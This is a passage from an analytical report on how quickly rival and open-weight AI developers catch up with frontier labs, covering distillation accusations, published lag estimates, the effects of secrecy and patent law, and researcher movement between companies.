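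OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, a White House official accused the company of large-scale distillation, but OpenAI's president thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI made the accusation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. This suggests that even a company that can inspect its own records may need months to decide whether a rival has copied from it.

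None of the three developers that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had earlier given a partial answer about whether it trained on rivals' outputs. Guo and colleagues say they trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models, but that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by those models. This explanation does not cover the exchanges that Anthropic reported in 2026.

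China's commerce ministry has replied more directly. In a July statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry repeated this in September and called distillation a neutral and common technique.

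The ministry is right that American companies use Chinese models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors from training on Claude and does not sell access to it in China. As evidence, Anthropic has published totals and its reasons for blaming particular companies, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

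### How much distillation explains

Even if all the allegations are true, they do not establish how much the Chinese developers gained. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the 3.4 million that Anthropic first attributed to Moonshot would total about 7 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But 3.4 million is more than four times the number of examples DeepSeek needed to improve Alibaba's model so much. Distillation can therefore supply a tiny share of a model's training data and still greatly improve its reasoning.

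Several independent writers think the importance of distillation has been exaggerated. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers it a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but not the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was far from the only contributor. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its preliminary ECI score is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

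Staying on the trend is weaker evidence than it may seem, because earlier Chinese models may have benefited from distillation too. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer and has long supported restricting chip exports, argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that this strengthens the case for the restrictions.

A distilled model is most likely to acquire the abilities that its developer collected examples of. K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, but it was weaker at mathematics and far behind them in an independent British test of cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests these gaps could be a sign of distillation. They could equally mean Moonshot focused on the popular benchmarks in other ways.

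Anthropic considers it unlikely that distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, will keep the original's protections against misuse. This seems plausible if the developer collects useful answers and leaves out refusals. A rival with millions of Claude's answers would still have to work out its own architecture, data and training procedure, and would need the chips to run the training.

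Anthropic's new safeguards may now provide a better test of how heavily Chinese developers depend on Claude. In October, the company said early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese developers do depend heavily on Claude, their next models should fall further behind, unless they can switch to another company's model or already have enough data.

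### Attempts that nobody reported

AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and o1 are well known partly because somebody matched them. A company that failed to reproduce a rival's result would have little reason to announce it, and one that decided not to try would leave no record. These three successes therefore don't show how often such attempts succeed, since there could have been five attempts or fifty. DeepSeek did publish an account of its failed approaches, which is unusual, but only after finding one that worked.

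All three results were also in fields where outsiders could easily check their own progress. Protein researchers have a large public database of known structures, and a computer can mark a mathematics answer. Guo and colleagues warn that reliable rewards are much harder to design for tasks such as writing, where a model can learn to score well without getting better at the task. A rival who saw such a result might search much longer for the method, because it would be harder to tell which attempts were working.

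## How quickly do rivals catch up, and has secrecy slowed them?

Researchers have measured how quickly rivals caught up with many models besides AlphaFold and o1, mostly by comparing the test scores of open-weight and closed models. In 2026, their estimates put the best open-weight models roughly two to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the tests and on what counts as catching up. The leading closed laboratories overtake one another within weeks. These leads are short for companies that publish so little about their methods. Secrecy may still have slowed their rivals, because nobody knows how quickly they would have caught up if the methods had been published.

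### Starting and stopping the clock

Researchers measure a capability lag by choosing a benchmark score and counting the time between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview set new highs on several benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

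A researcher who wants to know whether lags are growing has to decide how to date this one. A forward-looking measure dates it to September 2024 and shows how long o1-preview's lead lasted. A backward-looking measure dates it to January 2025 and shows how old the closed models were when the best open model matched them.

People usually want the forward-looking measure because they want to know when rivals will match what today's best model can do. But rivals haven't yet matched many of the scores of recent models, and leaving those scores out makes recent lags look too short. Suppose rivals will match half of a new model's scores after three months and the other half after nine. A researcher who checks after four months and averages the lags only for scores already matched will get three months, when the true average is six. The backward-looking measure avoids this bias because it covers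 only gaps that have closed, but it gives no information about gaps that are still open, some of which could turn out to be much longer.

### What the estimates show

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME gave the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

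Epoch AI later switched to its own index, the ECI, and got much shorter lags. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months (3.5 as calculated, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 index points, since the start of that year. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because the earlier interval includes four months.

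A separate analysis from 2026 used 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private, and measured the lag at roughly every five percentage points of score on each, for a total of about 110 lags. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, based on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Of 324 open models, 23 scored higher than every earlier open model. The recent ones among those 23 were about 2 to 3.5 months behind the first closed model with the same score.

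Several groups have measured the lag in cyber capabilities separately, because it indicates how long defenders have before anyone can download a comparable model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. It also tests whether they can break into simulated networks step by step. The main network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

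Lyptus Research, which measures the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, found that open models lagged the best models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In the same study, that length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 for the best models, so open models could manage tasks about half as long.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, they were six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack.

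| Estimate | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | General capability | About 12 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of cyber task | 5.7 |
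| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Testers can get quite different estimates of how far the same model lags behind its rivals. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. At least four groups compared it with older closed models, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research firm SemiAnalysis, which combined several tests of programming, web research and office work (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

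| Tester and test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The table shows the longest lag on the longest tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's main network and then got stuck. AISI considers the long-task results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model can stall either from a lack of cyber skill or from losing track of a long plan.

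The estimated lag depends as much on what counts as catching up as on the choice of test. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so an open model that is probably still worse can count as having caught up. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six.

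Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out on 20 April 2026, about two points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025. A simple comparison of scores therefore puts Kimi at least five months behind. But the models' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and under a lenient rule Kimi could count as level with Gemini or even with something newer. The average gap of 8 points is also larger than "four months" suggests. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

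The same leniency may explain much of the apparent fall in the lag, from a year in 2024 to three months in 2025. In the 2024 report, Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to match GPT-4. In the 2025 analysis, the same model was level with the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only a month old. Llama scored 128 and Claude 130, a difference too small for Epoch AI to distinguish the two statistically.

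### Public and private benchmarks

The lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, most likely because developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Interconnects presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to seem always close behind the best closed models, but calls it naive to attribute their success to this alone. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of such tuning and warns that its index could understate the gap.

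Some of the difference could come from how researchers run the tests. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developers, and faulty software at those companies can slightly lower a model's scores. A few of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC Prize has to send its questions to closed models through the developers' own services. Either kind of exposure could raise closed models' scores and exaggerate their lead.

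Missing data are another weakness of the 17-benchmark analysis. No benchmark covers every model, so the analysis relies on judgements about whether an untested model would have reached a score sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it where they thought it had rejected too much. Many of the older scores came from the developers themselves. The public and private benchmarks still showed a similar trend over time, although they had no tests in common.

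The gap may be wider in ordinary work than benchmarks show, because closed developers have more business customers and so get more feedback from real use. This is speculation, but it fits the experience of Cloutier and colleagues, who prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own combined test. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

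### Whether the gap is shrinking

Researchers also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. According to yaroslavvb, it was widest in December 2024, at almost ten months, and has shrunk since. The disagreement comes largely from two DeepSeek models released less than a month apart. DeepSeek-V3, released in December, did not reason at length and only matched Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. R1, released in January, came close to o1. The gap therefore tends to shrink if measured from V3 and grow if measured from R1.

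Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that open developers took half as long to catch up in each period of language model history as in the one before. The three periods are early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). Open developers took 8.5 months to overtake o1-preview in the reasoning period and 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5 in the agent period.

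The result rests on only three periods and depends on which models mark the start and end of each lag. The 8.5-month lag ends with an updated R1 from May 2025, the first open model to beat o1-preview on their combined score, but the original R1 had matched o1-preview on some tests after 4.3 months. They start the agent period with Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests and open developers took 6 months to overtake it, which would make the drop from 8.5 months well under half.

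AISI found a narrower gap in cyber capabilities in 2026 than in 2025, but it measured this against models released up to February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains AISI had seen, and AISI warned that open models might not match these gains as quickly. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test.

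### How fast the lead changes hands

Open-weight developers are usually not a frontier laboratory's closest rivals. By Epoch AI's count, the median model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has stayed there for about seven weeks. GPT-4 stayed the longest, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The race between leading developers had become close, according to scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 in December, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 in early February. Two weeks later Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, and two weeks after that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7. Each step is much smaller than the scores' uncertainty of several points either way, so some of these changes of leader may not be real. Other closed developers were not far behind. Meta's Muse Spark scored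 155.1 in April, about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed that level.

Fast turnover in the lead is poor evidence that laboratories copy one another. Planning, training and testing a large model takes months, so a company that beats a rival's new model after seven weeks must have started work long before the rival released it. The leaders have probably been developing similar models in parallel, using similar amounts of computing power and much the same published research. They may also have learned of each other's plans through staff who changed employers.

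How often the lead changes also depends on how often companies release models. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent period, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning period and 213 before that. If a company divides one large improvement into four smaller releases, the lead will tend to change more often, even if rivals catch up no faster.

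### Has secrecy slowed them?

The simplest test is to compare lags before and after the leaders stopped publishing. Other groups took seven months to beat GPT-3, whose method was public, and 23 months to release an equivalent to outsiders. They matched o1, whose method was secret, in about four months. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because by 2024 far more companies also had money, chips and experienced staff, and had seen that large language models were worth building.

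A fair comparison would need the same rivals to try to match the same model, once with the method published and once without, and nobody can run that experiment with frontier models. As a rough limit, if publication could at best have eliminated a lag of four to ten months, secrecy accounts for no more than that. It probably accounts for less, because a follower with the full method still needs time to build and train its own version. Chai Discovery, for example, took four months to match AlphaFold 3 with a published method.

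This limit applies only to models that the public can test, and release dates hide how long each company already had its model:

real lead = lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held back its own

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic held Mythos for about 114 days before releasing Fable 5, if training finished in mid-February 2026. If two releases were four months apart, and the leader had waited 114 days after training while the follower had waited one month, the real lead, measured from the end of training, would be nearly seven months. A lag measured between releases also leaves out internal models that are never released, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

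People who think secrecy has largely failed can make a strong case by comparing how much computing power rivals used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Moonshot could hardly have done this with methods much less efficient than OpenAI's, so it must have found or learned good ones despite OpenAI's secrecy. Cloutier and colleagues go further and argue that nothing stays secret forever, because other laboratories work out each advance and reproduce it.

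Kimi's result has other possible explanations. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot may have distilled American models or tuned its own model to the benchmarks. It could also learn from DeepSeek and other followers that still publish, which may have offset the leaders' secrecy.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that the leaders have stayed ahead, by most of a year on private benchmarks, and that the lag might have been much shorter if they had published. Even a few months can be valuable when products are replaced about every seven weeks. But the leaders also have more computing power, more customers and more customer data, which would have kept them somewhat ahead anyway. Neither a steady lead nor a short lag is therefore good evidence of whether secrecy works.

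Keeping a model off the market may protect a lead better than keeping its method secret. Rivals can test a released model, show it to investors and train their own models on its answers (distillation), but they cannot do any of this with a model kept internal. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, the restricted and unreleased models of 2026 should be harder to match than o1 was. Published estimates of how far rivals lag cannot confirm this because they exclude those models.

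### Evidence from patents and a programming contest

Economists have better evidence on disclosure from other fields, where a law or an experimenter decided who could see what. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) studied the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999. Before the act, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent. The act made it publish most of them 18 months after filing, about two years earlier than before.

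Citations might have changed around then for unrelated reasons, such as the technology boom. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu therefore compared American patents with European patents that covered the same inventions but were not affected by the new law. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that companies wasted less effort duplicating each other's inventions.

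After the law, listed companies raised their spending on research and development by about 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay in how long patents in their field had taken to be granted. Companies in the slowest fields gained the most from early publication because they had previously waited longest to see their rivals' work.

The finding that inventors build on each other's work sooner when they can read about it probably applies to AI too. Without publication, some groups also repeat work, as outside teams did when they tried tree search to reproduce o1. So secrecy about methods probably slows rivals somewhat. But the study relies on citations, which show only that a later inventor or a patent examiner knew of the earlier work, not how many months secrecy adds to a capability lag.

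The effect on research spending applies less well to AI laboratories. A patent owner has a legal right to stop others from using the invention, and so loses relatively little from early publication. An AI laboratory that publishes an unpatented training method has no such protection. Its managers might well spend less on research that competitors could use for free, as Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found for corporate science.

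Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran an experiment, described in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They divided 733 participants in an online programming contest into comparable groups working on the same computational biology problem. Competitors in the open groups could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while solutions in the closed groups stayed secret until the end.

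Fewer people took part in the open groups, and they put in less effort, presumably because others could copy their solutions. Their solutions were still better on average because they concentrated on approaches that had already done well. People in the closed groups worked harder and tried a wider range of approaches, and the quality of their solutions varied more.

This is the most direct evidence that disclosing a method helps competitors in the middle of a race, because the groups differed only in what they could see. It also suggests that openness has a drawback, because if everyone can see the leading approach, most will improve on it and fewer will look for a different one. Rivals who cannot see it may be slower on average but more likely to find a method the leader has missed.

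Participants in the contest needed only a computer and some spare time, so a good idea was worth copying at once. A frontier AI developer that reads a rival's method may still have to buy chips, collect data and spend months on training. Publishing a method should therefore shorten the lag most for well-funded laboratories that lack only the idea, and much less for a group like EleutherAI that lacks chips.

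## How much knowledge moves with people who change employers?

If a rival has not published how it built a model, an AI group can hire someone who helped build it. Researchers often move between frontier laboratories, and hiring from competitors spreads technical knowledge in many other industries. But no study appears to have measured how much such hiring shortens capability lags in AI. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from surveys of manufacturers, changes in employment law and counts of who moved where.

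### What a departing researcher knows

Someone who leaves a frontier laboratory may know its unannounced results and plans, the size and cost of its training runs, its exact training recipe and the approaches that failed. They also have practical skill, such as noticing early that a training run is going wrong, which people could rarely learn from papers even when laboratories published freely.

Under American law, former employees may use their general skill and experience in a new job, but they may not pass on trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In practice the boundary between skill and secrets is blurred, because researchers who have spent a year finding out which training settings work cannot forget them when they change jobs. The table gives rough judgements of how long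 each kind of knowledge stays useful.

| Knowledge | Usual legal position | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased results and plans | Trade secret | Weeks to months |
| Scale and cost of training runs | Trade secret | Up to a year |
| Exact recipe, data and code | Trade secret | Months to a year or two |
| Failed approaches | Can be a trade secret | A year or more |
| Practical skill | Free to use | Years |

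Knowledge of unreleased results loses its value fastest because a product launch makes them public, and a new model typically leads Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. Figures on training scale stay useful longer, but leading models' training compute grows about fivefold a year, so last year's figure is a poor guide to this year's. Skill stays useful because many of the same problems come up again with larger models. Cottier's estimate that a GPT-3-like model takes about four experienced people also suggests that a few can be enough to develop one.

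Knowing what failed can save a lot of money. Suppose a company has five equally promising approaches, only one of which works, and each costs $10 million to try. It would need three attempts on average to find the one that works. A new hire who saw two of the others fail at a rival reduces that average to two, which saves $10 million on average without revealing which approach the rival adopted. But the advice could be wrong, because a good idea can fail when someone tests it with faulty code or on too small a model.

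### How quickly secrets leaked in older industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months, and of how a new product or process worked in detail within about a year. The survey counted leaks by any route, so it does not isolate the effect of hiring. A year would also be slow for AI. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, so either secrets leak faster in AI or rivals can often match a capability without them.

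Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies in 130 lines of business to rate several ways of learning about a rival's technology, including hiring the rival's employees, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
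| Publications or technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

On average, companies rated hiring about as effective as publications and meetings, but its ratings varied more between industries. For new processes, the middle three-fifths of industries rated hiring between 2.7 and 5.0 and publications between 3.4 and 4.7. Respondents who found hiring useful also tended to find publications useful. The two may therefore work best together, perhaps because an experienced engineer gets more out of a paper. If so, hiring would only partly make up for the loss of publications.

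Hiring can provide know-how that documents leave out. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70% of the original developer's time and 65% of its cost. But for about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development, often because the developer had specialised know-how that patents did not disclose. Von Hippel (1988) adds in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers who lack such know-how have good reason to ask colleagues at competing companies, so some of it can spread without anyone changing jobs.

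### What changes in non-compete law show

Economists study how much knowledge moves with workers by looking at changes in the law on non-compete agreements, contracts that forbid workers to join or start a competing business. Courts in some American states have made these agreements easier to enforce, usually for reasons unrelated to how well local companies were doing. These changes provide a better test than simply comparing companies that hire many people from rivals with companies that hire few, which would be misleading because successful companies attract more applicants.

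Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied every change in US state law on enforcing noncompete agreements from 1991 to 2014. They compared states before and after their first change with states whose law stayed the same. After an average-sized tightening of the law, a state produced 16–18% fewer patents, counting often-cited patents more heavily, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Listed companies spent 10.4% more on research and development relative to their assets, presumably because their staff could not leave so easily with the results, but they still obtained fewer patents.

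It is less certain that patents fell because knowledge stopped moving. Johnson and colleagues estimate that inventors changed jobs only 3.5% less often, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Either each move matters a great deal or something else contributed, such as the 3.1% fall in new businesses.

Two further tests suggest that knowledge was lost, but neither is conclusive. Patents fell most in the technology fields where inventors' moves fell most. The estimated fall was also larger for patents that cited other American companies' work than for those that did not. Over ten years, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), though the evidence was somewhat stronger over the first five years (p = 0.072).

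Free movement may also help some companies more than others. *Worker Heterogeneity and the Effect of Non-Competes on Firm Performance* (He and Wintoki, 2026) found that when states weakened enforcement of non-competes, more productive inventors moved to more productive companies. If AI works similarly, leading laboratories will learn more from one another's staff than weaker competitors will. But these studies measure patents and company performance, and nobody can convert a 16% fall in patents into months of capability lag.

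### Who has moved between AI companies

The best scholarly data on AI workers end in 2022, just as laboratories were becoming more secretive. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of companies that hired AI workers from other companies received 73% of those workers in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Companies more central to this network later had higher market values, even after accounting for the size of their AI workforce. Investors may value such companies for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about how much technical knowledge the new staff brought.

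Figures for individual frontier laboratories come mostly from recruiters, investors and the press. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta (Fortune, 2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

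These ratios do not show how many people moved, and many of those who left may not have joined a competitor. They are also a poor measure of which company learned more. If eight people move one way and one moves the other, both companies can learn something, and the one person may know more about the next model than the eight.

An analysis by the data company Zeki Data found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining researchers and engineers, while DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing them (Fortune, August 2026). *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (The Business Index, 2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind join Anthropic.

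Counts that rely on news reports can differ widely. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Keenable's *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* (2026) covers almost the same period but lists 19 moves, 8 of them to Meta. In both counts, Meta was the main destination in 2025, but neither gives a reliable total, and news reports may miss job changes by less famous employees.

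Meta's recruiting comes closest to testing whether hiring helps an AI company catch up. By Keenable's larger count, 13 researchers joined Meta in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. Ten months later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had two months earlier. The new staff probably contributed, but Meta could also afford a lot of computing power, and nobody knows what its existing team would have built without them.

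Some of the people who moved in 2026 had led important projects. In the same week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for his work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shazeer presumably knew a lot about Gemini's methods and Google's plans, though the law may limit how much of this he could use.

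People also return to companies they have left. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 former OpenAI employees to her start-up, Thinking Machines. Two senior members, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), another co-founder, Lilian Weng, was reportedly rejoining OpenAI that summer. A company that loses staff to a start-up may therefore learn from their work there if they return.

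An AI group can catch up with a leader without hiring the leader's employees. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes DeepSeek as staffed entirely by domestic researchers, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad. DeepSeek evidently did not need many former employees of American laboratories to match o1, though it may have learned from those laboratories in other ways.

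### Paid leave at DeepMind and the rules in California

Johnson and colleagues note that non-compete agreements are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are headquartered. A researcher there can move to another laboratory almost immediately, though trade-secret law still applies.

DeepMind has more control over its staff in Britain. Some have contracts that prevent them from working for a competitor for up to a year while Google keeps paying them, according to a Business Insider report that heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* summarises. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* says the wait is some months for many people and a full year for some senior researchers.

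One former DeepMind employee said of a year's wait, "That's forever in AI." The employee was anonymous and worried about finding a job, but the remark fits the measured capability lags, most of which are under a year. A researcher who waits that long will keep most of their skill, but what they know about their old employer's plans will be much less useful.

### xAI's lawsuits

A laboratory can sue over what departing employees take with them. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former employee in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reports that, in the case against OpenAI, xAI claimed eight employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI.

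In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI argued that xAI had not claimed that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the alleged trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

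xAI's revised complaint focused more on what OpenAI had wanted to learn. It alleged that OpenAI sought information from an engineer, Xuechen Li, because it was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked for it and that it had obtained no xAI secrets. In June, Lin dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

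Lin ruled only on whether xAI had alleged enough for the case to continue, so the dismissal leaves open whether any secrets reached OpenAI. Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls one of the hardest questions in such cases. Copied code might leave traces in a company's files, but there would be almost no trace of an experiment the company skipped because a new employee expected it to fail.

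### Could hiring replace publication?

Hiring could replace some of what the leading companies used to learn from one another's papers. It may be a better way to learn practical skills and find out which approaches failed, which papers often left out. But many groups can learn from the same paper, while a new employee's knowledge goes to one company that has good reason to keep it secret. The companies that can attract such people also tend to be rich and successful already, so hiring is likely to help small developers and universities much less than publication did.

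A move can also weaken the company that loses the employee. A laboratory that publishes a method still has the people who understand it, but if several of them leave, it may struggle to continue their work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that frontier laboratories are constantly absorbing new people while losing important knowledge of how their own systems work. Hiring from a rival can therefore narrow a gap by weakening the rival as well as strengthening the new employer, though one departure may have little effect on a company with good records and a large team.

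Academics, forecasters and the public learn very little from these moves. They may see that a well-known reinforcement learning researcher has joined a rival and guess what the rival is working on, but they cannot find out what the researcher told their new colleagues. Governments can hire former laboratory staff, but confidentiality agreements may restrict what these people can say, and their knowledge of unreleased models soon goes out of date.

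## Has closed development made outside forecasts worse?

Closed development has made it much harder for outsiders to predict a frontier model's performance from its size and training compute, which readers of OpenAI's early papers could roughly do. Outsiders can still extend the trend in published test scores, which has stayed fairly regular since laboratories became secretive. But that trend covers only models that outsiders can test, and some models exist for months before outsiders can test them. Forecasters also made large errors in 2021, when papers still disclosed methods, so secrecy about methods can't be the only cause of forecasting errors.

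### Two ways to forecast

A forecaster who works from inputs estimates how much compute and data a developer will use, then applies a scaling law to predict the model's loss. The forecaster still has to judge how well a model with that loss will perform useful tasks. A forecaster who works from outputs ignores the training process, plots the scores of past models against their release dates, and extends the line.

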